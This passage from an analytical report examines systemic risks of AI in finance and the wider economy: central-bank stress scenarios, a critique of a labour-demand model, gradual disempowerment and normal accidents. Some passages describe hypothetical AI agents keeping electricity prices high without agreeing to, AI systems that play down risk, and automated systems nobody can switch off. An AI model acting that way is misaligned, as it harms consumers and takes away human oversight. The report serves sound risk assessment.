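| 2 | Few providers | One provider's failure affects many firms |
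| 3 | Similar models | Firms build up the same risks and react alike |
| 4 | Excessive trust | People take more risks and check less |
| 5 | Speed | Market reactions feed on themselves and are harder to stop |
| 6 | Opacity | Firms can conceal information more easily |
| 7 | Malicious use | Fraud, cyberattacks and market manipulation become easier |
| 8 | False output | Many people act on wrong information |
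| 9 | Reliance on past data | Models cope badly with rare events |
| 10 | Untested legal status | A legal setback could hurt providers or financial firms |
| 11 | Inscrutable decisions | Users may rush to withdraw when they discover a flaw |

Eleven features and five sources make 55 pairs, each a possible scenario for a test, so the map helps testers avoid overlooking one. It can't replace a test, because the ranking doesn't show how much more dangerous the first feature is than the second. The committee put monitoring first, which matters because supervisors can't list firms' exposures without seeing how those firms use AI.

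The committee concentrated on how AI changes the supply of financial services, but noted that an AI failure in the power grid or a telecoms network could quickly become a financial crisis. A map for health care would need other sources of risk, because a lack of substitutes matters far more on a hospital ward than leverage does.

### What a fall in AI share prices would cost

A crash in AI shares could cut British output by 2.2%, according to a scenario in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026. In the scenario, investors decide that AI will be less productive and profitable than they thought. American share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens persistently. Higher borrowing costs for companies account for 1.1 percentage points of the lost output,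 lower share prices for 0.8, and other effects for 0.3.

The Bank concluded that British banks could cope, because its 2024 and 2025 stress tests had included worse recessions. But in the AI scenario the markets for British and American government debt kept working well, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more significant if those markets had come under pressure. If investors expected less growth from AI, government debts would look harder to repay, so the same event could plausibly disrupt those markets too. The 2.2 points are probably better read as an estimate for a crash in which they keep working.

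The figure may also be out of date. The Bank's July report said that AI companies' modest debt had helped to contain the immediate risk, but that this was changing fast. In December 2025, analysts expected the five largest data-centre companies to invest less than $600 billion in 2028, and by July they expected more than $1 trillion. By November, those companies' financial commitments had passed $4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 warned that this financing was linking markets more closely, making stress more likely to spread. The Bank had noted in July that financial firms might struggle to work out how much they stand to lose, because AI companies borrow in so many ways. A stress test is limited by its list of exposures, which here has gaps even within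 finance.

### What the Federal Reserve counted

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published its own review on November 13, 2026. The half-yearly report examines vulnerabilities such as high asset prices and heavy borrowing, along with near-term events that could interact with them, but it is not a stress test. This edition looked closely at debt for data centres and other advanced computing. Companies had issued $680 billion of this debt in 2026 by October, about five times the total for all of 2023, according to Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*. Its share of borrowing by highly rated non-financial companies rose from under 6% to about 31% over the same period. Public debt of this kind now exceeds $1.1 trillion, and further private loans are hard to count, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*.

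Schroeder describes a figure of more than $3 trillion in commitments as covering debt, guarantees and leases that have not begun. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, applied it only to obligations that don't appear as debt on the balance sheets of the seven largest AI companies. The breakdown in Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) fits Barr's version, with more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts and nearly $1 trillion of future leases. In that case, the companies' ordinary debt of under $1 trillion would be additional.

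These figures are the most the companies could owe, not what they expect to lose. If a company guarantees that another firm's chips will keep a resale value of $10 billion, it pays nothing if the chips hold that value and $4 billion if they drop to $6 billion. A fall in demand for AI could trigger many of these guarantees at once. It would also hurt the banks, since the largest American ones have close to $1 trillion at stake in technology firms, data-centre developers and the utilities that supply them.

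*Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes at length a speech in which Barr described two ways such a fall would reach the rest of the economy. Companies would invest less, and investment is part of national output. People who had lost wealth would spend less. Barr didn't estimate the size of either effect.

The Federal Reserve also reported that 87% of the market contacts in its survey named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. That is 20 of only 23 respondents, so each respondent moves the result by more than four points. The spring survey must have had a different number of respondents, since no share of 23 people comes to 50%, and part of the rise may come from who answered. The survey is decent evidence that professionals are more worried, but it doesn't measure how likely a crisis is.

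### Testing what AI does once firms use it

AI shares could crash while every AI system worked perfectly, and a fault that stopped the AI in hospitals and freight depots for a day might barely move share prices. Central banks' calculations so far mostly cover how companies pay for AI, which is the part that can be tracked through debts and prices.

Officials have described the other dangers but have not quantified them. *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (CNA, 2026) reports Barr's concern that trading models could act as a herd. Ross and colleagues have simulated this in a market with one stock. Barr also warned that AI agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up a bank run.

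A simple calculation shows the second danger. Suppose customers want to withdraw £15 billion from a bank that has £20 billion of assets and can sell up to £3 billion of them a day. If the withdrawals take ten days, the bank needs £1.5 billion a day, which it can easily raise. If AI agents make all the withdrawals in one day, the bank is £12 billion short, although it owns enough to pay everyone. A central bank could lend it the difference against its assets, provided the loan is available as quickly as the agents act. Cecchetti and colleagues include changes to central bank lending among their proposals.

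In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee that risks from advanced AI in finance are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". Claims Journal reports that AI is one option for the Bank's next system-wide scenario, though the Bank has not decided. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank has committed to including threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience test, which examines how financial firms would cope with sophisticated cyberattacks and the disruption they cause.

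The 2027 test will examine the real-world effects of AI more directly than the others, though it focuses more on attackers who use AI than on faults in the AI that banks use. Its method may also be easier to apply outside finance. Under British rules on operational resilience, a financial firm must set the longest outage of each important service that customers could tolerate, so the pass mark is a length of time. A hospital or a power company could set one too, because it doesn't depend on capital or a share price.

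### Chen's test of falling demand

Xupeng Chen, an engineering researcher at New York University, tested the economy itself instead of its banks. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, asks what would happen if AI worked well and replaced workers very quickly. A firm that replaces staff with AI saves money, but its former staff then spend less, so other firms sell less. Those firms may respond by replacing staff themselves. Chen follows the process through the labour share, which is the part of national income that people earn as wages, about 56% in the United States:

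yearly change in labour share = −(d × f) − (β × π) + ρ

Here d is the fraction of the tasks AI could do that firms give to it, and f is direct replacement of workers, which speeds up when AI improves faster. π is the shortfall in sales compared with what firms expected, and β is how strongly firms react to it by replacing more staff. ρ is new work that AI creates for people.

Chen distinguishes three regimes. If new work outpaces replacement, the labour share holds steady or rises. If replacement outpaces new work but AI improves more slowly than some threshold, the labour share settles at a lower level. If AI improves faster than that, the labour share falls towards zero unless the government steps in.

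The next table gives Chen's three scenarios. The two middle rows are calculated from the paper's parameters (d = 0.8, and f equal to 0.15 times AI's growth rate) and do not appear in the paper itself. They assume that replacement rises in proportion to AI's growth rate.

| | Slow | Rapid | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in AI capability | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Labour share lost to replacement, points a year | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
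| Labour share regained from new work at the start, points a year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chen's estimate of the change in consumption over ten years | None given | −5% to −12% | −15% to −30% |

In the slow scenario, replacement and new work nearly balance, because Chen set the amount of new work to match history. In the rapid scenario, the net loss is 1.9 points in the first year, before any feedback.

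Chen compares the rapid scenario's drop in consumption with the 5% drop in the 2007–09 financial crisis. But that crisis took six quarters, and a similar fall spread over ten years would leave far more time to react. One assumption also exaggerates the fall. Chen assumes people spend 85% of wage income and 15% of capital income, so moving 10 points of national income from wages to capital cuts spending by 7 points. Chen notes that estimates of the share of capital income people actually spend are 30–40%. At 35%, the cut would be 5 points.

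Falling wages would reach the banks through mortgages. Chen considers a reliable borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments, and estimates the chance of default as

Φ(−ln r ÷ s)

where r is the ratio of income to debt payments, s is how much income varies (0.2 here), and Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. The chance of default is 2.1% at first. It rises to 18% if the borrower loses a fifth of their income and to 40% if they lose three tenths. The best-paid fifth of Americans do roughly half to two thirds of all consumer spending, and many of them have jobs that AI can do. Their mortgages could therefore be a common exposure that lenders have treated as many separate small risks. Chen adds that a wider crisis would also require the losses to be lasting, to hit many borrowers together, and to happen when lenders would not renegotiate.

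Chen ran the model 2,000 times with randomly chosen inputs to see how much the results depend on them. In the typical run, new work made up for the lost jobs. In about 14% of runs, demand fell short by more than 30%. Chen likens this figure to the chance of a major financial crisis in a given decade, but it only measures how often the chosen inputs produce a crisis in this model, and a different range of inputs would give a different percentage.

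### A problem in the stability proof

Chen's threshold between a fall that settles and one that runs away comes from a proof about small disturbances. The proof calculates a number, λ (an eigenvalue), which is negative if disturbances fade and positive if they grow:

λ = −(d × f′ − ρ′ + β × c)

f′ is how strongly replacement responds to AI's growth rate, ρ′ is how strongly new work responds to AI's capability, and c is the fraction of wages that people spend. Chen writes that the economy is stable when d × f′ is "not too large" compared with ρ′ + βc. The printed formula implies the reverse. A larger d × f′ makes λ more negative, so the economy becomes more stable as AI replaces workers more readily. A larger ρ′, which ought to help, makes it less stable.

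With Chen's values, d × f′ is 0.12, βc is 0.255 and ρ′ is close to zero, so λ is about −0.37. Half of any disturbance would be gone within two years. Chen says the threshold follows from setting λ to zero. But AI's growth rate affects λ only through f′, which the calibration fixes at 0.15, so no speed of AI progress would make λ zero.

The proof seems to differentiate with respect to the wrong variables. λ should measure how the yearly change in the labour share responds to the labour share itself, but f′ and ρ′ are responses to other things. Chen's equation gives a different answer. If firms keep expecting their old level of sales, a one-point drop in the labour share reduces spending by 0.7 points of national income, and firms respond by cutting the labour share by roughly another 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 points a year. The drop then grows at any speed of AI progress, doubling in a little over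 three years. If firms instead adjust their expectations immediately, π is zero and the spiral never starts. So whether there is a spiral depends on how quickly firms learn, which the model doesn't specify. The proof also leaves out that falling wages would make AI less attractive to employers, which would slow the spiral.

Chen refers readers to an online appendix for the full derivation, but the printed formula and the printed condition can't both be right. Putting Chen's values into the formula also gives a threshold of about 45% growth a year. Growth in the extreme scenario is only 40%, so none of the three scenarios should run away, yet Chen presents the extreme one as doing so. The simulations may still be sound if they use the equation for the yearly change and not the threshold. Until someone checks them, the paper is better evidence that this kind of crisis is possible than of how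 fast AI would have to improve to cause one.

In Chen's rapid scenario, large government transfers keep the labour share above 40% if they begin within half a year. Chen estimates that new transfer programmes take one to three years to set up, so only existing schemes such as unemployment insurance could deliver the money in time.

### New work, lower prices and the tests for 2028

The first of Chen's two arguments against the crisis is that automation has historically created about as much new work as it destroyed. AI could do the same by making some services cheap enough for many more people to buy, or by making doctors' time more valuable. Chen suspects this time may differ because AI is improving quickly and taking over office tasks, where much of the new work used to appear.

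The weak-link model strengthens the case for workers. Chen's main calibration sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, so the share of spending on each task stays fixed however cheap it becomes. If AI does half of all tasks and becomes ten times cheaper at them, the tasks that people still do receive 50% of spending with an elasticity of 1, but 76% with an elasticity of 0.5, because customers spend the savings on whatever remains scarce. A fall in the labour share would then require AI to keep taking over new tasks, not just get better at those it already does.

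The other argument is that lower prices can make up for lower wages. If wages fall by 5% and prices by 8%, people can buy about 3% more than before. Debt weakens this effect because mortgage payments don't fall with prices. A household that spends 30% of its original income on its mortgage could buy less than 1% more of everything else. If prices fell by only 5%, the same household could buy about 2% less of everything else, even though its wage would buy as much as before.

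Chen lists four findings that would together largely refute the scenario by 2028:

- Wages in the occupations most exposed to AI grow at least as fast as the average.
- New kinds of work that complement AI appear at least as quickly as they did in earlier waves of automation.
- AI lowers the prices of major goods by more than it lowers wages.
- Defaults and borrowing costs don't rise in the private credit and mortgage markets most exposed to AI.

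Such conditions are unusual and useful in a stress test, but two of them could fail for reasons unrelated to AI. In Chen's own data on 22 groups of occupations, wages in the exposed groups were already growing more slowly in 2015–19, before generative AI. After Chen subtracts that earlier trend, the extra slowdown in 2019–23 could easily be chance (p = 0.14), and ChatGPT existed for only the last part of that period. Higher interest rates alone could raise defaults. The Bank of England raised its rate this autumn, and Milliken and Seers (2026), in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that markets expect more increases.

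Chen would treat slow wage growth in occupations exposed to AI, together with rising credit stress, as a sign that the crisis had begun. But an ordinary rise in interest rates could cause both. A fairer test would compare wages in exposed occupations with their own earlier trend, and loans to exposed borrowers with similar loans to people whose jobs AI can't yet do.

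## Which dangers would an economy-wide assessment still miss?

Comparing people whose jobs AI can do with people whose jobs it can't yet do works only while there are still jobs AI can't do. A whole economy is harder to assess because there is only one, and nobody can rerun it without AI to see what would have happened. Sceptics have several other reasons to think a full assessment is impossible. Each has a decent reply, though most of the replies are incomplete.

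### One economy and no control group

Regions and sectors adopt AI at different times, so an assessor can use late adopters as a control group. Economists call this method difference in differences. Suppose hospitals in one region start using an AI scheduling system, and serious disruptions there rise from 10 a year to 14. In a neighbouring region without the system, they rise from 10 to 12. The assessor assumes that disruptions would have risen by two anyway and concludes that the system caused the other two.

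That works only if the regions don't affect each other. The neighbour's extra disruptions may have come from patients whom the first region's hospitals turned away. In that case the system caused four disruptions in the first region and two in its neighbour, six in total, or three times the estimate. Comparing both with a region too far away to receive those patients would expose the error. But a distant region doesn't help if hospitals everywhere already order medicines through the same AI model, because a fault in the model raises the count in every region and the subtraction removes its effect from the result.

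Staggered adoption therefore works well for measuring how AI affects the firms that adopt it, but not for measuring contagion or common exposure.

### Too many combinations

US infrastructure policy defines 16 sectors, which form 120 pairs, 560 groups of three and 65,519 groups of two or more in total. An agency that ran one exercise a week would need more than two years to cover the pairs, nearly eleven to cover the groups of three and about 1,260 to cover all 65,519.

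Most of these links are weak, so the agency could reasonably test only the strong ones. A fault in crop-monitoring software, for example, has little to do with card payments. But the agency first has to know which links are strong, and how much sectors pay each other is a poor guide to that.

Other dangers come from many AI systems interacting inside one sector. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes hypothetical scenarios for a smart electricity grid and a welfare system. In the grid, AI agents that trade electricity might all make the same trades at once, or keep prices high without agreeing to do so. In the welfare system, agents might end up scoring citizens. Testing one agent at a time would probably miss these dangers, so a regulator would have to simulate the whole market.

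When nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance, banks can use a reverse stress test, which starts from a failure and works back to whatever could cause it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that AI agents generally leave assessors unable to list these scenarios. For a city, the test might start from an evening when ambulances arrive 40 minutes late. Planners would list what an ambulance needs, including clear streets and free dispatchers, and then ask what could remove each of these. This greatly reduces the number of combinations to consider, but it finds only causes that the planners can think of.

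### Disasters that have left no data

By the rule of three, a clean record says little about harms rarer than the record is long. Nagaraj and Lee show how much else is missing. They start from the standard formula for a bank's expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the chance of default, the share of the money lost and the amount owed. Their version for an AI agent is

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

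where the blast radius is how much the action can reach. If an agent mishandles one payment in 10,000, each mistake loses 30% of the money and the typical payment is £50,000, the expected harm is £1.50 per payment. A bank could get all three numbers from its own logs.

Assessment gets harder with many agents, because the assessor also needs to know the rate at which one agent's failure sets off others and the chance of a fault that hits all of them at once. Nagaraj and Lee call estimating such quantities from real deployments "the hard, unsolved problem", and they don't solve it. Every number in their paper is illustrative, so their theorems describe the shape of the risk but not its size in any real market.

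An assessor can sometimes limit the damage from a failure without knowing its probability. If no agent may spend more than £1,000 a day, no agent can lose more than that in a day. But suppose there are 10,000 agents, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day. About ten fail on a typical day, and together they lose at most £10,000. A fault in a model they all share can cost £10 million in a day, even if every agent stays within its limit. The limit therefore has to cover the combined spending of all the agents that a single fault could affect.

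Nagaraj and Lee go further and prove that limits, monitoring and reversal can't remove the risk of harm that is both shared and irreversible. Only prevention can, either by taking the dangerous action out of the agents' reach or by ending their dependence on one model. The proof partly assumes that reviewers cannot catch an irreversible action in time, which is too strong for many cases, since a bank clerk can stop a suspicious transfer before it goes out. Still, prevention makes assessment easier, because nobody needs to know how often an agent would misuse an ability it doesn't have. But removing an ability also removes its benefits, and some abilities can't be given up, such as a grid-balancing system's ability to switch power off.

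Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also assess risk without assigning a probability. They split a path to catastrophe into steps, such as a fault, its spread and a failed attempt to stop it, and require separate evidence for each. Blocking one essential step lowers the risk of that path, even if nobody can say by how much. The risk from other paths may stay the same, so this approach does not give the total risk.

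### Agents that copy each other

Even a complete table of which sectors use which models would miss one exposure that sectors share, because AI agents increasingly read and respond to each other's output. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents defer to each other more under stress, they will move together even if they run on unrelated models.

A simple model shows how strong this can be. If each agent moves by its own judgement plus a fraction λ of the others' average move, a shock that reaches all of them has 1 ÷ (1 − λ) times its original effect. If stress raises λ from 0.5 to 0.6, the multiplier rises from 2 to 2.5, which is tolerable. The same increase from 0.85 to 0.95 raises the multiplier from about 7 to 20.

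Nagaraj and Lee think a supervisor who can ask for only one number should ask how much more AI agents defer to each other under stress. Researchers have measured this deference in a controlled setting, but not how it changes in a crisis. Experiments on groups of agents could measure both, so this gap may close sooner than the others.

### Firms react to being measured

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. AI safety measures are vulnerable to this problem, known as Goodhart's law. California requires robotaxi companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, but a company could answer every call in time and still take half an hour to move a car that is blocking the street. Measuring the time until the street is clear would be better, because a company can improve that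 figure only by clearing streets faster or by misreporting.

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people adapt to policy, so a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another. Suppose a government correctly finds that AI outages cost hospitals very little because the hospitals keep paper records. It then builds a national backup system, and the hospitals, feeling safe, stop keeping paper records. The old cost estimate is now far too low for any outage that also stops the backup.

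Warnings change behaviour too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies to AI an old idea from sociology, that people act on what they believe about a situation, whether or not it is true. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. An assessment that named a weak payments company could make that company fail in the same way. A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. If hospitals read that an AI outage would leave them without enough staff and hire more people, the forecast turns out wrong because they acted on it.

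Assessments are usually meant to change behaviour, so the fact that they do is hardly a reason to abandon them. But it makes their forecasts difficult to check, because a year without harm after a warning could mean that the warning worked or that there was never any danger. Assessors can record whether firms prepared, which helps a little to tell these two cases apart.

### Evidence that goes out of date

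A developer may replace a model before anyone has enough data to judge it. Nagaraj and Lee put a cost on this for security. They assume that a defender has to expand monitoring in step with attackers' capability, which grows at a rate g. If r is the rate at which the defender discounts future costs, the total cost of keeping up is

K ÷ (r − g)

where K is the yearly cost at the start. With their values of K = 0.5 and r = 10%, the total is 5 if attackers don't improve, 10 if they improve by 5% a year and 50 at 9%. Removing the dangerous ability costs 2, once, however fast attackers improve.

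Nagaraj and Lee overstate how soon it becomes impossible for the defender to keep up. With a budget of 8, the defender can keep up only while attackers improve by less than 3.75% a year, and the paper claims that no finite budget is enough beyond this rate. By its own formula, a budget of 10 is enough at 5%, and keeping up becomes impossible only as the attackers' rate of improvement, g, approaches r. The model also holds the price of monitoring fixed, although AI should make monitoring cheaper. If the price fell by 4% a year, defending against attackers who improve by 9% a year would cost the same as defending against attackers who improve by 5% at a fixed price. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the main unknown is how fast attackers' capability grows, and that someone still has to estimate it.

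Evidence about the setting where a model is used stays valid longer than evidence about the model. The number of days a hospital can run without its AI depends on its staff, records and suppliers, and a model update doesn't change it. That capacity declines over time, so an assessor would need to repeat the test every few years.

### Gradual disempowerment

Unlike the dangers discussed so far, the one Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't require anything to fail. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and audiences. If AI removes that need, people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state together.

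One danger begins with ordinary business decisions, when a company replaces staff with AI because it is cheaper and better, and its competitors have to follow. *Systemic Risks*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, retells a story about where this could end. In it, companies that keep people involved in decisions are slower than fully automated ones, so they disappear. The remaining companies pursue rough measures of human welfare and use up resources that people need to live. By then nobody can switch the system off, because everyone depends on it.

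A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work loses money when they strike or fall ill, so it has a reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this reason would be much weaker if income moved away from wages and the government were funded mainly by taxes on AI profits. The government would also have AI tools for influencing what people think, which would make organised resistance harder.

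Culture changes for a similar reason. Ideas that killed people or made them unable to work used to die out with the groups that held them. That check weakens once people's work is unnecessary. By then, AI may also be producing most of what people read and watch. Each change makes the others easier. For example, people with less money have less political influence, and a state that needs them less has less reason to protect their income.

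Every sector could pass its safety tests throughout this scenario, because the tests measure whether AI does a job well, and it does. A good safety record would probably speed up the process, since it is the best argument for handing AI the next decision. Kulveit and colleagues add that making each AI system follow its developer's intentions is not enough to stop the process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

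People can delegate tasks to AI without losing power. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if humanity has lost both its influence over the long-term future and any realistic means of regaining it. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights hasn't lost any important power if it can take back control next week.

### Is it plausible?

The most detailed criticism is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Davidson calls very rough. Davidson's main objection is that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. People with money would still decide which films and books succeed. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies could ask honest AI advisers what was about to happen and agree to prevent it. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated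 among a few people. Davidson thinks extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe from misaligned AI are each about ten times more likely than everyone losing power even though developers had solved the technical problem of alignment.

Ownership is weaker protection than this suggests because it depends on enforcement by the state, which is one of the institutions in question. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. British laws still need the King's assent, but he doesn't decide what they contain. However, British kings lost their power through civil war and the threat of more, so the loss was obvious.

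The difference between the two outcomes matters less for assessment than for the argument, because the sector tests would show nothing wrong even if a few hundred owners kept control while everyone else lost it.

Davidson also suggests that people can deal with the problem as it appears, with better information and more capable AI to help. This is a strong argument against worrying about any slow danger, but Davidson's own best case for the other side gives a reason to doubt it. People might adopt beliefs that justify handing over control and prefer AI systems that play down the risk, so that few would want to see the warning signs even though they were public.

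Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues' scenario leaves out politics. It includes feedback that makes the process worse but none that slows it, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People would organise, strike and vote, which makes a smooth decline less likely, though the conflict could itself be dangerous. Jedlička expects that some of the worst disruption may come from people reacting to AI they think is coming, before it arrives, which a test of deployed AI systems could not detect.

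Another critic, in *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions the argument's assumption that institutions serve people well enough today to correct their own mistakes. If they don't, the loss begins earlier and there is less to lose.

### Indicators of lost influence

*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, collects figures on AI's role in the economy, culture and society. Such figures are easy to misread. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that a programmer who uses AI for all their code may have gained or lost control over their work, and the usage figure is the same in both cases. The post suggests interviewing the people involved.

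*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in individual conversations between people and chatbots. It links these signs to the larger process through competition, because teams of people and AI may do work that reflects human values less well than people would alone, and still outcompete them by being faster. Counting such conversations could give an early warning, but it wouldn't show whether the disempowerment was permanent.

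In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) measure influence through coalitions. A coalition is decisive if it can settle a question whatever everyone else wants, and minimal if removing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who is in them.

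For example, in a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

| Seats held by AI | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

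Giving the first of five seats to an AI removes six of the ten coalitions in which people could decide by themselves, though people still hold the other four seats. The smallest winning coalition has three members in every row, so an assessor who tracked only its size would miss this change.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state, in which one minimal coalition decides everything. The committee could reach it with only three AI seats if all three run on the same model and always vote alike, since they would then act as one member who wins every vote. A single human dictator would also fit the definition, so the measure detects concentrated power whether people or AIs hold it. Given Davidson's argument, that may be an advantage.

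Votes are easier to assess than control of the agenda, which Moon and Boudreaux list as a separate way for people to lose influence to AI. If an AI system shortlists three of 200 applicants and a human panel chooses among them, the panel has every vote but never considers the other 197. An assessor could check whether the shortlisting matters by sending the panel a few applicants whom the system had rejected and seeing how often the panel picks one. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it needed to, which is similar to Sienicki and Sienicki's test of permanence.

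### Normal accidents

Gradual disempowerment would at least take years, and people are already debating the idea. Other failures may be impossible to describe before they happen, as the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

A system is complex, in Perrow's sense, if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't see at the time. It is tightly coupled if each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department takes months to reach another. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow expected such systems to have serious accidents eventually, however careful their operators, and therefore called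 these accidents "normal".

AI may make more of the economy tightly coupled and complex. Agents tighten the coupling by acting in seconds, and shared models add complexity by connecting sectors that have no dealings with each other. Perrow also warned that safety devices can make a system more complex, and both the stalled Waymos and the CrowdStrike outage began with a safety measure.

Perrow's critics point to organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and attributed their safety to constant practice, overlapping duties and giving junior staff the authority to stop an operation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons and found enough near misses to side mostly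 with Perrow. Even if the Berkeley group is right, its lesson is hard to apply to an economy, because a carrier's crew practises together every day under one captain, while a hospital, a power company and an AI developer may never have had any contact.

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow's two properties are too vague to measure. If nobody can say how complex a system is, no accident record can prove the theory wrong. Hopkins also argued that most major accidents, including Three Mile Island, followed warnings that managers had missed or ignored.

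San Francisco's blackout fits this objection fairly well, because perhaps nobody would have predicted that damp in an electrical cabinet would delay an ambulance by way of a taxi company's remote staff. But the city had already had trouble getting help from Waymo's hotline that June. Since the weakest part of the chain had failed before, this kind of failure was foreseeable, even if the exact sequence of events and the date weren't.

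Perrow's theory also suggests loosening the coupling, a defence that doesn't rely on foresight. Releasing updates in stages, as CrowdStrike promised to do, protects most computers even from faults that nobody imagined, provided the faults show up in the first stage. It doesn't protect against a fault that lies dormant until a particular date or a rare event triggers it everywhere at once.

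## What would a workable assessment measure, and who could carry it out?

Releasing an update in stages only helps if someone decides what evidence would justify moving to the next stage. A hold point is a stage at which further scaling pauses until that evidence exists. A software company can set hold points for its own updates, but for an economy, someone has to gather evidence from sectors that don't normally share it and specify in advance which results would delay further scaling.

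The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a list of indicators in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The list covers only finance, but many of its indicators would also work for a hospital or a power company. An economy-wide assessment would need at least the five measurements below. The last column contains suggestions, not existing rules.

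| Measurement | Who holds the data | Collected now? | A reading that would stop further scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use and autonomy in each sector | Firms that use AI | Use, widely; autonomy, patchily | AI does more unsupervised work than firms have shown they can take back |
| Incidents per unit of exposure | Firms and their suppliers | Rarely outside road transport | The upper bound on the rate is worse than the human baseline |
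| Share of each model and supplier | Developers and cloud companies, and partly their customers | Partly, in finance | Vital services in two linked sectors rely on one model, with no tested alternative |
| Time to switch supplier or return to manual work | Nobody, until someone tests it | Seldom | It takes longer than the people who depend on the service can wait |
| Results of joint exercises | The regulators that run them | Mostly within single sectors | The sectors failed the last exercise, or have never held one |

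### What authorities collect today

British financial regulators have some of the best data on AI autonomy. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey of AI use in October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% used agents, or planned to, for tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments. British regulators could therefore still set hold points for payments before most banks reach them. Participation was voluntary, however, and most of the detailed results rest on 105 responses, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

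The survey has appeared every two years, which is slow for this subject. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that the share of the most important AI systems that came from outside suppliers rose from 35% to 53% between 2024 and 2026. Other countries do little better. Of the 28 authorities that answered the FSB, fewer than half collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often.

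The main obstacles those authorities reported were inconsistent definitions, cost, the many AI suppliers that fall outside financial regulation, and, hardest of all, working out which AI services are critical. Some firms that buy a model and adapt it count it as a supplier's, while others count it as their own. If firms attribute 39% of a sector's systems to suppliers, and another 20% are adapted models that firms call their own, then 59% actually depend on suppliers. Whether a service is critical depends on how each firm uses it and how many other firms use it too. Authorities mostly rely on the firms' own judgement, and banks had not generally rated CrowdStrike as critical before its update failed.

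Incident data have a different gap: Schwab and colleagues found that the rules they studied had no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, and no duty to report near misses. Suppose banks must report any fault that misdirects at least 1,000 payments, and one model misdirects 200 at each of 50 banks. No bank has to report the fault, although the model has misdirected 10,000 payments in total. The FCA plans to extend its incident reporting to significant AI failures and near misses, which should help if it also asks which model was involved.

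Lewis Silkin reports that the three largest suppliers of access to models made up 54% of the relationships that firms listed. That figure counts contracts, so a supplier that runs a bank's payments weighs the same as one that drafts its newsletters. It would be more useful to count the critical services that depend on one supplier or a closely connected group, as the FSB suggests. Developers could fill many of the gaps because they can see how much each direct customer uses their models, but the FSB found that surveys generally leave developers out.

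### The time it takes to switch

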